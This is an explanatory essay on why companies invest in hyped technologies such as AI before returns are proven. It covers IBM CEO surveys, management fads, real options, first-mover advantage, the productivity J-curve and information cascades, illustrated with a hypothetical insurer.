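# Why companies adopt hyped technologies before their returns are proven

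## What does it mean to adopt a technology before its returns are proven?

Companies often put money and staff into a new technology before anyone has shown that it pays. Economists and management researchers have studied this for decades, under names such as herding, bandwagons and management fashion, and they disagree about how much of it is sensible. Some early commitments are reasonable bets, since proof takes time and waiting also carries risks. Others come from imitation, pressure or good salesmanship, and people outside the company can find it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

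Many chief executives admit to the practice. IBM (2025), working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 CEOs in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Only 37% said that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. At least 27% therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second, and their reasons for investing early need explaining. The CEOs also reported that 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the return on investment (ROI) they expected, and that 16% had spread across the whole enterprise.

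For the 64% figure, IBM asked about "some technologies", so a CEO who had done this once, with any technology, could truthfully agree. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) applies the figure to AI in its headline, although the article itself says "some technology". The headline also treats a share of executives as a share of spending, which IBM did not measure. IBM did ask about AI in the same study, and found that 58% of CEOs in the UK and Ireland were pushing generative AI faster than some people in their organisation found comfortable (IBM, 2025). This is evidence that those CEOs were moving hastily, but not that fear was the reason.

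IBM also has a stake in the answers, because it sells AI and consulting. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who do not use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". A seller of AI gains when executives feel behind. Yet the full report of the survey, *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), has a chapter called "Ignore FOMO, lean into ROI" (FOMO is the fear of missing out). IBM also published the finding that three in four initiatives had missed expectations, which suggests it was not only trying to sell AI, though the finding could also help it sell consulting to companies whose projects disappoint.

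The 25% figure is also hard to interpret because it relies on CEOs' recollections of the past three years, judged against their own expectations. A project that was expected to return 40% but returned 20% counts as a miss, even though it made money. The other 75% may therefore include profitable projects, failures and projects too young to judge, in unknown proportions.

### Buying, piloting, deploying, scaling

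The word "adoption" causes some of the confusion because it can mean anything from buying a few subscriptions to rebuilding operations, so it helps to separate four stages. A company *buys* a technology when it pays for access. It *pilots* the technology when a limited group tries it for a limited time. It *deploys* the technology when staff or customers depend on it for real tasks, where it has permissions and its results have consequences. It *scales* the technology when use spreads across the organisation and the work changes to suit it.

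Surveys mix these stages together. In 2025, 61% of CEOs surveyed by IBM said they were actively adopting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and preparing to implement them at scale. A year later, IBM surveyed another 2,000 CEOs for *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026). 87% said they were actively embedding AI across workflows, but by the CEOs' own estimate only 25% of the workforce used AI regularly at work. These figures can both be true, because an organisation may have bought a tool for everybody but deployed it to only a few people.

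### What would count as proof

Return on investment is the gain from a project minus its full cost, divided by that cost. Almost all the difficulty is in estimating the gain and the cost. For example, a hypothetical insurer, Marlow Mutual, buys an AI assistant to help 500 claims handlers draft letters and summarise files. The licences cost $300,000 a year. In the first year Marlow also spends $400,000 on connecting the assistant to its claims system and training staff. Senior handlers spend $100,000 worth of their time that year checking drafts, and the checking continues every year. At the end of the first year the handlers have closed more claims than before, and the finance department values the extra work at $1.2 million.

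| What Marlow counts | Gain | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, licences only | $1.2m | $0.3m | 300% |
| First year, full cost | $1.2m | $0.8m | 50% |
| First year, full cost, minus gains that handlers without the assistant also made | $0.6m | $0.8m | −25% |
| Three years on that last basis | $1.8m | $1.6m | 12.5% |

The third row assumes that a comparable team without the assistant improved half as much, perhaps because the winter brought fewer storms. The fourth assumes that the gain stays the same and the one-off costs do not recur. On these assumptions Marlow breaks even after two years and profits in the third. The same purchase can look like a big success, a loss or a modest success, depending on whether Marlow counts the full cost, uses a comparison group and waits long enough.

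How much of this a company can know depends on the stage it has reached. When Marlow buys, it has no results of its own, only the seller's claims and perhaps the experience of other insurers, whose costs and insurance claims may differ from Marlow's. Its business case is a forecast. Every company therefore makes its first purchase before the technology is proven in its own business. That isn't reckless, but it matters how much the company commits before it has its own evidence.

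A pilot can supply the first such evidence, provided that similar handlers keep working without the assistant for comparison. But pilot results tend to be too favorable, because volunteers are keener than the average employee, the seller's engineers are on hand, and six weeks is too short to learn whether people will keep using a tool once the novelty has gone. After deployment, the costs also include errors that reach customers. These take longer to appear than the time savings, because a rare but expensive mistake may not turn up until the thousandth letter.

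Scaling creates a different problem, because once every handler has the assistant, Marlow has no handlers without it to compare them with. It must then compare itself with other companies or its own past, and both differ from Marlow today in many ways besides AI. For example, IBM reported in its 2026 study that "AI-first" organisations had 17% higher revenue growth over three years than all the others. It identified these organisations by a composite score of five characteristics, one of which was having a team to assess the impact of quantum computing. Companies that were already growing fast could better afford both such teams and AI. IBM reports the 17% near the front of the study, and cautions in the methodology at the back that its findings are "not causal relationships".

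Sometimes a company does not know what would count as a gain. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. Under uncertainty, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their odds. Under ambiguity, the outcomes, the odds or even the goal may be unclear. Marlow faces ambiguity if its directors cannot agree whether the assistant is there to speed up claims, reduce complaints or avoid hiring. IBM's 2025 report recommends a broader set of measures for such cases, including "innovation yield" and "time-to-insight". Broader measures can capture benefits that a narrow calculation misses, but each one added gives a disappointing project another way to be judged a success.

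### Hype, fads and fashions

Hype, in a neutral sense, is public expectation that exceeds the evidence available at the time, whether or not it later proves right. According to IBM, nearly half of the CEOs surveyed in 2024 expected generative AI to be mainly a driver of growth by 2026. In 2026, 10% said that AI was mainly driving growth, although the comparison is rough because the 2026 question was about AI agents. The share expecting AI to mainly drive growth by 2030 has risen to nearly three-quarters. That forecast exceeds today's evidence, so it counts as hype even though it may prove right.

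Researchers use the terms "fad" and "fashion" with some care. *A historical perspective on fad adoption and abandonment* defines fads as managerial interventions that appear "innovative, rational, and functional" and aim at better performance. This definition doesn't imply failure, and a fad that proves itself in enough different settings stops being one. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), the standard treatment of fashion, defines a fashion as a passing collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of good management. "Fashion setters" such as business schools compete to spread these beliefs. Abrahamson argues that a management technique must look both rational and progressive, whereas fashionable clothes may simply please. A finance director therefore cannot justify a purchase by its popularity alone.

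### Four explanations for one purchase

Researchers who studied how innovations spread paid little attention to fads and fashions until *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) attacked the assumption that innovations benefit those who adopt them, which critics call the pro-innovation bias. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson later explained that this bias rests on circular reasoning, since researchers assumed both that profitable innovations spread and that whatever spreads must be profitable. Anyone who believes both will ask how fast an innovation spreads but seldom how far, and will have little reason to study unprofitable innovations. Yet unprofitable innovations do spread. In the 1980s, amid a wave of enthusiastic press, American companies adopted quality circles, small groups of employees who met to solve problems in their own work. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson judge their value "equivocal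 at best".

The bias also matters outside universities. An executive who hears that most competitors have adopted AI and concludes that it must be profitable is making the same circular argument, because a high adoption rate is evidence of value only if the adopters had such evidence themselves.

Abrahamson instead proposed a typology based on whether the push to adopt comes from inside or outside the group of potential adopters, and whether they adopt through imitation or for some other reason.

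| | No imitation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Push from inside the group** | Efficient choice | Fad |
| **Push from outside the group** | Forced selection | Fashion |

Marlow's purchase of the assistant fits any of the four boxes.

*Efficient choice* was the dominant view in the older research. On this view, Marlow has a backlog of claims, its managers compare the assistant with hiring more people, and they buy it because they expect a gain, even if they aren't certain of one. Some versions of the theory assume that companies begin with poor information and revise their estimates as other adopters' results come in. Marlow would therefore still be making an efficient choice if it learned from another insurer's results, but not if it copied that insurer's decision without knowing the results.

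Under *forced selection*, Marlow's managers have little say. Suppose a larger group owns the company and has standardised on one supplier. Yazdifar, Askarany and colleagues, in *The Diffusion of Management Accounting Innovations in Dependent (Subsidiary) Organisations and MNCs*, describe a parent company that used its control of budgets and investment to impose its preferred techniques, and pressed a subsidiary to reject the costing system the subsidiary had chosen. Force can therefore block a technology as well as spread one. It may also be milder, since companies are quick to make changes that a powerful customer suggests.

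*Fashion* attributes the purchase to the influence of people who do not run insurance companies. Consultants, business schools and the business press present AI assistants as the mark of a well-run firm, and Marlow's executives follow their lead because they cannot judge for themselves. Abrahamson and Piazza observe in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature* that social media have since changed how managers come across new practices. That blurs the line between fashions and fads, because a manager can now see a consultant's pitch and a competitor's boast in the same feed.

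If the purchase is a *fad*, Marlow is copying other insurers. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson list several reasons why it might. Its directors may fear that customers and regulators will find an insurer without AI abnormal and withdraw their approval. They may fear that if the assistant works, Marlow will perform well below the average of its rivals without it. Or they may suppose that the early buyers know something they don't. The "risk of falling behind" in IBM's survey sounds most like the fear of performing worse than rivals, though an executive could also use the phrase for a careful estimate of lost business.

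Marlow could make money on the assistant even if it bought it to copy its rivals, and could lose money even if it calculated the returns first. The motives can also mix, as when a claims director calculates the returns and the board approves the purchase because two competitors have already bought. Abrahamson thought that the processes behind efficient and inefficient adoptions could operate at the same time.

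Researchers can sometimes tell the explanations apart by looking at who adopts and when. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite a 1974 study by Richard Rumelt of the multidivisional structure, in which a company splits into divisions that largely run themselves. In theory, this suits companies with many different lines of business. From the 1940s to the 1960s, such diversified companies were more likely than others to adopt it. After that the link disappeared, which suggests that later adopters had some reason other than the problem the structure was meant to solve.

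O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, offer one account of how adoptions of an innovation can go from good to bad. Early adopters tend to use it where it was first developed. As word spreads, companies in quite different circumstances adopt it without noticing the difference. In the pattern that most interested O'Neill and colleagues, the inefficient adoptions eventually outnumber the efficient ones. Averaging the results of all adopters would then make the innovation look like a failure, even though it had worked for the companies it suited.

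## When does it pay to adopt early?

A technology that will probably fail can still be worth trying if the company can test it cheaply and stop if the results are poor. This is the strongest argument for adopting early. Economists call such a trial a *real option* because it gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more once it knows more. The term comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today. If the share price falls, the holder loses only what the option cost.

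Business schools usually teach a simpler rule: invest whenever a project's expected gains, in today's money, are at least as large as its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1995) explain the shortcomings of this rule in *The New Option View of Investment*. Pindyck (1990) shows in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a company that follows it may accept projects it should postpone and reject projects it should at least begin.

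### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 30% chance of returning 300, and otherwise returns nothing. Committing to it now has an expected value of 0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10, so a company that must decide now should decline.

Suppose the company can first run a pilot that costs 10 and reveals which outcome it would get. The pilot has a 30% chance of succeeding, in which case the company spends another 100 and receives 300. If the pilot fails, the company stops and loses only the 10. The plan's expected value is 0.3 × (300 − 100) − 10 = 50.

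The odds of success are the same in both plans. The pilot adds value because it saves the company from spending 100 on a failure, and any pilot costing less than 60 would be worth running. A company that followed this plan many times would abandon 70% of its pilots and still make money. So although the CEOs IBM surveyed reported that only a quarter of their AI initiatives had met expectations, that alone does not show they were wrong to start them, because the answer also depends on how much they had spent before finding out.

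*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) sets out the general theory of spending in stages, in which a company can review a project repeatedly as new information arrives. Pindyck illustrates the principle with a factory that a company can build only this year, for $1,200. The factory makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now and from next year on will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it loses an average of $100. But if $50 of market research would reveal next year's price, the company should buy the research and build only if the price is going to rise, a plan worth $150 on average.

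This holds only if the company is willing to stop. If its managers go ahead regardless of the pilot's results, they pay 10 for information they ignore, and the plan is worth −20.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot's result is always right. Real pilots are sometimes wrong, and they are more likely to make a bad project look good than a good one look bad. Suppose all good projects pass the pilot, but so do half of the bad ones. Out of 100 such projects, the company would go ahead with 65, and 35 of those would fail. The plan would be worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.35 × 100 − 10 = 15. If more than about 71% of bad projects pass, the company would do better to drop the idea than to run the pilot.

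| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit at once | −10 |
| Run a pilot that is always right | 50 |
| Run a pilot that is right 80% of the time, for good and bad projects alike | 24 |
| Run a pilot that also passes half of the bad projects | 15 |
| Run a pilot and go ahead regardless | −20 |
| Wait for free, reliable information and lose nothing by the delay | 60 |

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model by Richard Jensen in which a company receives a series of favourable and unfavourable signals about a technology. After each signal, the company revises its estimate of the odds that the technology is profitable, and it adopts once the estimate passes a threshold. It will eventually adopt a profitable technology, but misleading early signals or too much initial optimism can also lead it to adopt an unprofitable one. When each signal costs money, the company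 may also make the opposite mistake and give up on a technology that would have been profitable.

### When it is better to wait

A company may be able to get the same information free by waiting to see how other companies fare. If the payoff is still 300 when the information arrives, waiting is worth 60, compared with 50 for the perfect pilot, and the difference is the cost of the pilot. But rivals may have taken some of the gain by then. Waiting is better than the pilot only if 0.3 × (X − 100) > 50, where X is the delayed payoff, so X must be above about 267. The pilot is therefore the better choice if waiting would reduce the payoff by more than a ninth.

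These sums ignore interest and assume a perfect pilot. If the wait lasts a year, the pilot produces results immediately and the interest rate is 10%, the delayed payoff must stay above about 283 for waiting to win. The flattering pilot is worth only 15, so waiting beats it if the delayed payoff exceeds 150. A company that distrusts its own pilots therefore has more reason to let others go first, provided it can trust what it hears from them.

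The decision also depends on how much money the company could get back. If it could recover 60 of the 100 after a failure, committing at once would be worth 32 instead of −10, and if it could recover 86 or more, it should skip the pilot. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) states the general principle that waiting would have no value if an investor could always recover the cost. Marlow Mutual can stop paying for its AI assistant's licences after a year, but it can't recover the $400,000 it spent on connection and training. It therefore has little reason to delay buying a few subscriptions, but much better reason to delay rebuilding the claims department around them.

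Waiting can be valuable even when a project would make money today. McDonald and Siegel consider a project with a fixed cost, F, and benefits whose value, V, moves up and down at random. The investor can go ahead at any time but cannot undo the decision. If the investor is indifferent to risk, the best policy is to go ahead only when

V / F ≥ b / (b − 1)

where b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r. Here r is the interest rate, α is the expected yearly growth of the benefits, and σ² is the yearly variance of that growth. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth and a variance of 0.02 (a typical swing of about 14% a year), b equals 2, and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the benefits instead shrink by 5% a year, as they might when competitors are catching up, b is about 6.3. The investor should then go ahead once the benefits exceed the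 cost by 19%. A modest rate of erosion removes most of the reason to wait.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared thresholds of this kind with Canadian copper mines' decisions about capacity and found a good fit. But mines can look up the price of copper every day, while a company considering AI has no quoted price for what it would be worth in its own offices.

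The choice between a pilot and waiting therefore depends largely on where the missing information will come from. By waiting, Marlow can learn whether assistants get cheaper and whether other insurers run into trouble with regulators, but not whether its own handlers will trust the drafts or whether its old claims files are tidy enough for the assistant to summarise. In Pindyck's formal models, too, uncertainty favours delay if it resolves with time, and an early first stage if only spending can resolve it.

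Rapid improvement is another reason to wait. Hoppe describes models in which the announcement of a new discovery leads companies to postpone buying the current version. She also cites a study by Weiss of printed circuit board manufacturers, in which uncertainty about technological progress discouraged adoption of a new production process. But a technology that keeps improving gives companies the same reason to wait every year, and a company that always waits will never adopt it. American steelmakers may have waited too long for the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first major US producer adopted it in 1964, yet by 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of the industry's capacity. Hoppe takes that share as a sign that the furnace was generally profitable, but Doraszelski, another economist she cites, suggests that the steelmakers may have been waiting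 for it to mature.

### Racing a rival

A rival can give a company a reason to adopt early, because whoever adopts first may take business from the other. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses this competition. In the simplest version, two companies both know that a technology works, and the cost of adopting it falls over time. A company earns most when only it has the technology, less when both have it, still less when neither does, and least when only its rival does.

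Suppose Marlow and its one rival each want to adopt in year three, when the price has dropped, and lead until the other follows in year five. If Marlow plans to move in year three, the rival does better by moving just before. Marlow then does better by moving just before that, and so on. Each company has a sound reason to move earlier, but they end up adopting so early, and at such a high price, that leading is worth no more than following. Economists call this *pre-emption*.

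Fudenberg and Tirole's result about equal payoffs holds for two companies but not always for more. They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both companies may choose to adopt late.

The more serious limitation, for a new and hyped technology, is the assumption that everyone knows it works. In Hoppe's own model, the technology may turn out to be worthless, and the second company learns whether it works from the first company's experience. If success is likely enough, the companies still race to adopt first. Below a critical probability, each would rather let the other go first, and the follower does better. The case for racing is therefore weakest when a technology is least proven. The CEOs who spoke to IBM said that the risk of falling behind drives some of their early investments. But unless they think the odds of success are high, the theory gives them a reason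 to let a competitor adopt first.

There is little evidence that companies actually race each other to adopt new technology. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers in the 1960s, which looked at markets where one of two papers had closed. The surviving paper was less likely to adopt offset printing presses than if its rival had stayed open, as one would expect if rivalry had been speeding up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in the UK found little sign that a company's place in the order of adoption affected when it adopted.

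### First movers and fast followers

A more familiar argument for adopting early is *first-mover advantage*, the benefit a company gains by entering a new market early. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, think that anyone who claims this advantage should be able to name the mechanism behind it, and they offer four. A pioneer may be able to keep its technology to itself. It may secure scarce resources, such as good locations or a place in customers' minds. Its customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch to a competitor. Its product may also become more valuable as more people use it (a network effect).

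These mechanisms protect companies that sell something new, but a company that adopts AI is usually a buyer. Marlow can't keep its assistant to itself, because the supplier will sell it to every other insurer. Switching costs are a disadvantage for Marlow, since it is now the customer that finds it hard to leave. It might gain by hiring the few people who understand both AI and insurance claims before its rivals do. Otherwise it would have to use the assistant to offer something policyholders notice, such as payment within a day, and then keep those policyholders once other insurers offer the same.

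The record of moving early is mixed even for sellers. Pioneers tend to have larger market shares. Among money market funds, for example, Lieberman and Montgomery report that first movers averaged 29.2% of the market, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. But Boulding and Christen found that pioneers made higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Golder and Tellis, who traced the history of 36 product categories, found that 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the companies that became early market leaders. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of those classifications, such as counting Xerox as a late entrant in copiers when it pioneered plain-paper copiers.

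Many researchers had missed the pioneers that failed because their databases began with the first company to succeed, so they often counted a surviving follower as the pioneer. Companies that pioneer successfully may also be unusually capable, and might have done well whenever they entered. In *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (UCLA Anderson Review, 2026), Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he still thinks small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer.

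Followers have advantages. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and did so for 60% of such innovations within four years. Lieberman (2010), in *First mover advantage*, sees merit in established companies tracking a new market and entering as rapid growth begins, when the industry may already have converged on a standard design. Companies that move too early can find that the necessary companion products aren't ready. Adner and Kapoor, whose work Lieberman and Montgomery also describe, found that makers of chip-manufacturing tools gained nothing by pioneering a new generation while other suppliers were still struggling with the masks and chemicals it needed. An insurer could likewise gain nothing by buying an assistant before anyone had worked out how to connect one to a claims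 system.

A company can follow only if another adopts first. In one of the models that Hoppe surveys, every company prefers the others to move first, and there is a chance that none ever does. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* models two companies that may hold back because of the usual value of waiting or because they hope to come second. When demand is high, a company that holds back for the second reason gives up profits it could already be making. A follower also needs to see the leader's results, and it learns very little from a competitor that announces a purchase and then says nothing more about it.

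### Being able to learn from others

Seeing the results may not be enough if nobody in the company can interpret them. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal define the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. They draw on research about individuals, including an experiment in which students who had already learned one programming language, Pascal, learned a second one much more effectively than students starting from nothing.

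If companies learn in the same way, one that ignores a field early on may find it hard to catch up later. The first project may therefore be worth doing partly because it makes the second easier, and a return calculated on the first project alone would leave out that benefit. Early experience may also help with timing. In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, a later model, the same two researchers argue that absorptive capacity lets a company predict more accurately how a technology will develop.

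This argument supports starting early much more strongly than it supports starting big. Cohen and Levinthal stress that brief exposure isn't enough and that intensity of effort is critical. Marlow would learn little by giving all 500 handlers a login and a one-hour course. It would probably learn more, for less money, from twenty handlers who used the assistant every day for six months and met each week to review its mistakes. Expertise can even make a company slower to buy. In another of Jensen's models, companies that are better at gathering information set themselves a stricter standard and tend to adopt later. Among the circuit board manufacturers Weiss studied, those with more skills and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early.

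### The productivity J-curve

Suppose Marlow adopts early, and a year later its productivity has fallen. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a reason this might happen even if the investment is a good one. The paper is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but which pay off fully only after companies change how they work. Redesigning jobs, training staff and writing new procedures are investments, just as building a factory is, but accountants and statisticians mostly don't record the result as an asset.

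This distorts measured productivity twice. While the company is building the unrecorded asset, its productivity looks too low because nobody counts the asset as output. Later, when the company uses the asset to produce things that are counted, its productivity looks too high because nobody counts the asset as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

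Marlow's 500 handlers might normally close 100,000 claims a year, or 200 each. In the year of the change, 50 of them spend all their time redesigning the work, and the other 450 close 90,000 claims. Measured productivity falls by 10%, to 180 claims per handler, although nobody is working less effectively. If the new procedures then allow all 500 to close 115,000 claims a year, or 230 each, Marlow will have lost 10,000 claims in one year and gained 15,000 in each year after it.

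Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, reports Wang's finding that companies that invested in fashionable information technology had lower returns than their competitors at first and higher returns later. The investments may not explain the later gains, since companies that can afford several years of lower returns may have been stronger to begin with. Moser also warns that looking only at returns neglects the risk that such an investment will produce no benefits.

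One objection to the J-curve is that executives can use it to excuse any failure. A hopeless project and a promising one in its dip may have the same disappointing figures, and the executive in charge of either can ask for another year. Researchers have since tested the theory on data about AI, but Marlow can't tell from an average across many companies which kind of project it has.

Marlow can, however, check whether investment explains its dip. If it bought licences and left the work as it was, it has built no hidden asset to explain the low return. The dip should also be about the size the investment would cause. Taking 50 handlers off claims can explain a shortfall of 10,000 claims, but not 25,000.

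The theory allows the dip to continue while the company keeps investing in the change, so the decisive test should start when the redesign is finished and the 50 handlers return to claims. If, a year later, handlers are still closing only 200 claims each and the claims have not become harder, the J-curve is the wrong explanation and the reorganisation has failed. It would also count against the theory if the teams that reorganised most did no better than similar teams that only received the software. Marlow should write down the date and the target before it starts, because by the time the results are due, someone may have a career interest in changing them.

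Even if the J-curve is real, Marlow gains from adopting early only if the reorganisation is slow and hard to copy, so that competitors that adopt later have to go through most of the same dip. Otherwise, a competitor that waits three years might copy the finished procedures, hire some of the people who wrote them and get through a much shallower dip.

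## How can sensible companies copy one another into a bad investment?

A company that waits for its competitors usually learns what they bought well before it learns whether the purchase paid off. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently showed that copying a choice before its results are visible can be each company's best decision and still lead a whole industry into the same mistake. Economists call this process an *information cascade*, in which each decision-maker rationally follows earlier ones and ignores their own information. The result in these models doesn't depend on anyone being careless, worried about their reputation, or better off merely because others have made the same choice.

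### How a cascade starts

Suppose insurers decide one after another whether to buy an AI assistant that starts with an even chance of working. An insurer gains as much if the assistant works as it loses if it doesn't, so it should buy whenever it thinks the assistant will probably work. Each insurer does its own evaluation, which is right two times in three. It can see what earlier insurers decided, but not what their evaluations found. If the earlier decisions and its own evaluation together leave the odds even, it follows its own evaluation.

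An insurer called Ashby decides first. It has only its own evaluation to rely on, so it buys if the evaluation is favourable and declines if not. Anyone who sees Ashby buy therefore knows that its evaluation was favourable.

Brock decides next, after seeing Ashby buy. Brock buys if its own evaluation is also favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two evaluations cancel out, the odds return to even, and Brock follows its own evaluation and declines. Brock's choice therefore also reveals its evaluation.

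Suppose both buy, and Marlow Mutual decides third, after an unfavourable evaluation of its own. Marlow can infer that the first two evaluations were favourable. The chance of this combination is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 if the assistant works and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 if it doesn't. The combination is twice as likely if the assistant works, so the probability that it works is 2/3, and Marlow should buy despite its own evaluation.

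Marlow would have bought whether its own evaluation was favourable or not, so a fourth insurer learns nothing from the purchase. Like Marlow, the fourth insurer has two favourable evaluations and its own to go on, so it buys too, as does the hundredth. An insurer that sees 100 buyers should be 80% confident that the assistant works before looking at its own evaluation, the same as if it had seen only the first two.

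If the assistant doesn't work, Ashby and Brock both get a wrong evaluation with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both get a right one with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two insurers start afresh. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the probability that it agrees on the wrong choice is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

On average this takes 3.6 insurers, and the evaluations of the rest go unused. The calculation is the same for a technology that works, so there is also a 1/5 chance that the whole industry rejects something it should have bought.

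| How insurers decide | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own evaluation | 33% |
| Each also sees earlier choices, once a cascade has formed | 20% |
| All follow the majority of 21 pooled evaluations | 6% |
| All follow the majority of 101 pooled evaluations | 0.03% |

Copying is sensible for an individual insurer because it reduces the chance of error from 33% to 20%, but it also leads insurers to make the same mistake together. If 100 insurers relied on their own evaluations, about 33 would buy a useless assistant. If they watch one another, usually very few buy it, but one time in five nearly all of them do, even though their files together contain the evidence that would have prevented it.

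The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what undecided companies do. In the original version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided companies toss a coin. This makes the second company's purchase weaker evidence and raises the chance to 2/7.

Banerjee gives a more extreme example. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, and all start out believing that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, at 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them then get private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second falls back on the initial belief and also goes to A. Everyone else is then in the same position, and all 100 eat at A. If the second person had gone to B anyway, the third would have followed, and so would the rest.

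Banerjee calls this harm to those who decide later a "herd externality". One remedy is to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. If 21 insurers had to decide separately before anyone announced a choice, later insurers could follow the majority and be wrong only 6% of the time. The early insurers would make more mistakes than if they could see each other's choices, which is one reason they are unlikely to volunteer.

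### Why cascades break easily

Even after many companies have bought a useless product, one modest report can turn the industry against it. Suppose 50 insurers have bought the assistant in a cascade, and a university then publishes an unfavourable trial that is no more reliable than one insurer's evaluation. The trial cancels out one of the two favourable evaluations behind the cascade. An insurer whose own evaluation is unfavourable then faces even odds that the assistant works, so it declines, and insurers' choices again reveal what their own evaluations found. If the assistant is useless, the probability that the industry settles on rejecting it is 8/15, just over half. If the assistant works and the trial was misleading, the probability of lasting rejection is only 1/15.

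A steady supply of such reports works much better. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that a line of 1,000 people, each with private information that is right 75% of the time, ends in the correct cascade. The probability is 0.81 with no public reports, 0.86 with an average of one report per 1,000 people, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

The same report can do harm if it comes out too early. If it is slightly more reliable than an insurer's own evaluation and appears before Ashby decides, every insurer's best choice is to follow it. The industry then relies on a single piece of evidence and is wrong almost a third of the time instead of a fifth.

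A well-informed company has a similar effect. If Ashby is known to be slightly better at evaluating AI than everyone else, Brock defers to it, and the cascade starts one company earlier and on weaker evidence. An expert that decides later can end a mistaken cascade. In this example, an insurer whose evaluations are right more than 80% of the time should trust its own judgment over any number of earlier purchases. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, notes that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, had its junior judges vote first. A board could also have its junior members vote first to get their honest opinions of a technology.

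The mere possibility that circumstances have changed can also end a cascade. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth decision. People know how little evidence the cascade rests on, so they consult their own information again. The cascade then reverses more than 9% of the time, so behaviour changes more often than the right choice does. This may apply to software, where each new release gives companies a reason to question whether last year's consensus still holds.

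Real cases are harder to interpret. Hybrid corn spread in Iowa between 1928 and 1941, and farmers took an average of nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues see this as a possible cascade of rejection that ended when more evidence arrived. But a farmer who understood the value of waiting might have behaved in much the same way. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This could be a cascade that broke, or ordinary trial and error in which growers could judge the harvest in advance more easily than the taste.

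### When companies can see more, or less

In the basic model, insurers see every decision but no results. Seeing results usually helps, but it doesn't always prevent a bad outcome. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model with two possible projects. One either gains or loses 1, and the other either gains or loses 2. Once somebody has tried a project, everyone can see how it turned out. If early opinion favours the smaller project and it succeeds, everyone may copy it and never try the larger one, even if that would have gained 2. An industry that sees good results from AI drafting could likewise settle on it without learning whether a different use would have paid twice as much.

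Insurers may also see less than the basic model assumes. A company that buys an AI system may announce it, but one that considers a system and declines has little reason to tell anyone. In another model in the review, people see only how many others have adopted, and don't know how many decided before them. A cascade of rejection then cannot start, and in a large population a cascade of adoption is almost certain, whether or not the product is good. The result changes if people know roughly how late they are in the sequence. Marlow could then reason that if only six insurers have bought a product that has been on sale for five years, many others probably considered it and declined.

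The word "adopted" also leaves out how much a company bought. Cascades form easily when there are only two choices, because a hesitant buyer then looks the same as a convinced one. If companies could match their spending closely to their confidence, and others could see the amounts, each purchase would show how confident the buyer was. Marlow should therefore care whether Ashby bought 20 licences or 5,000.

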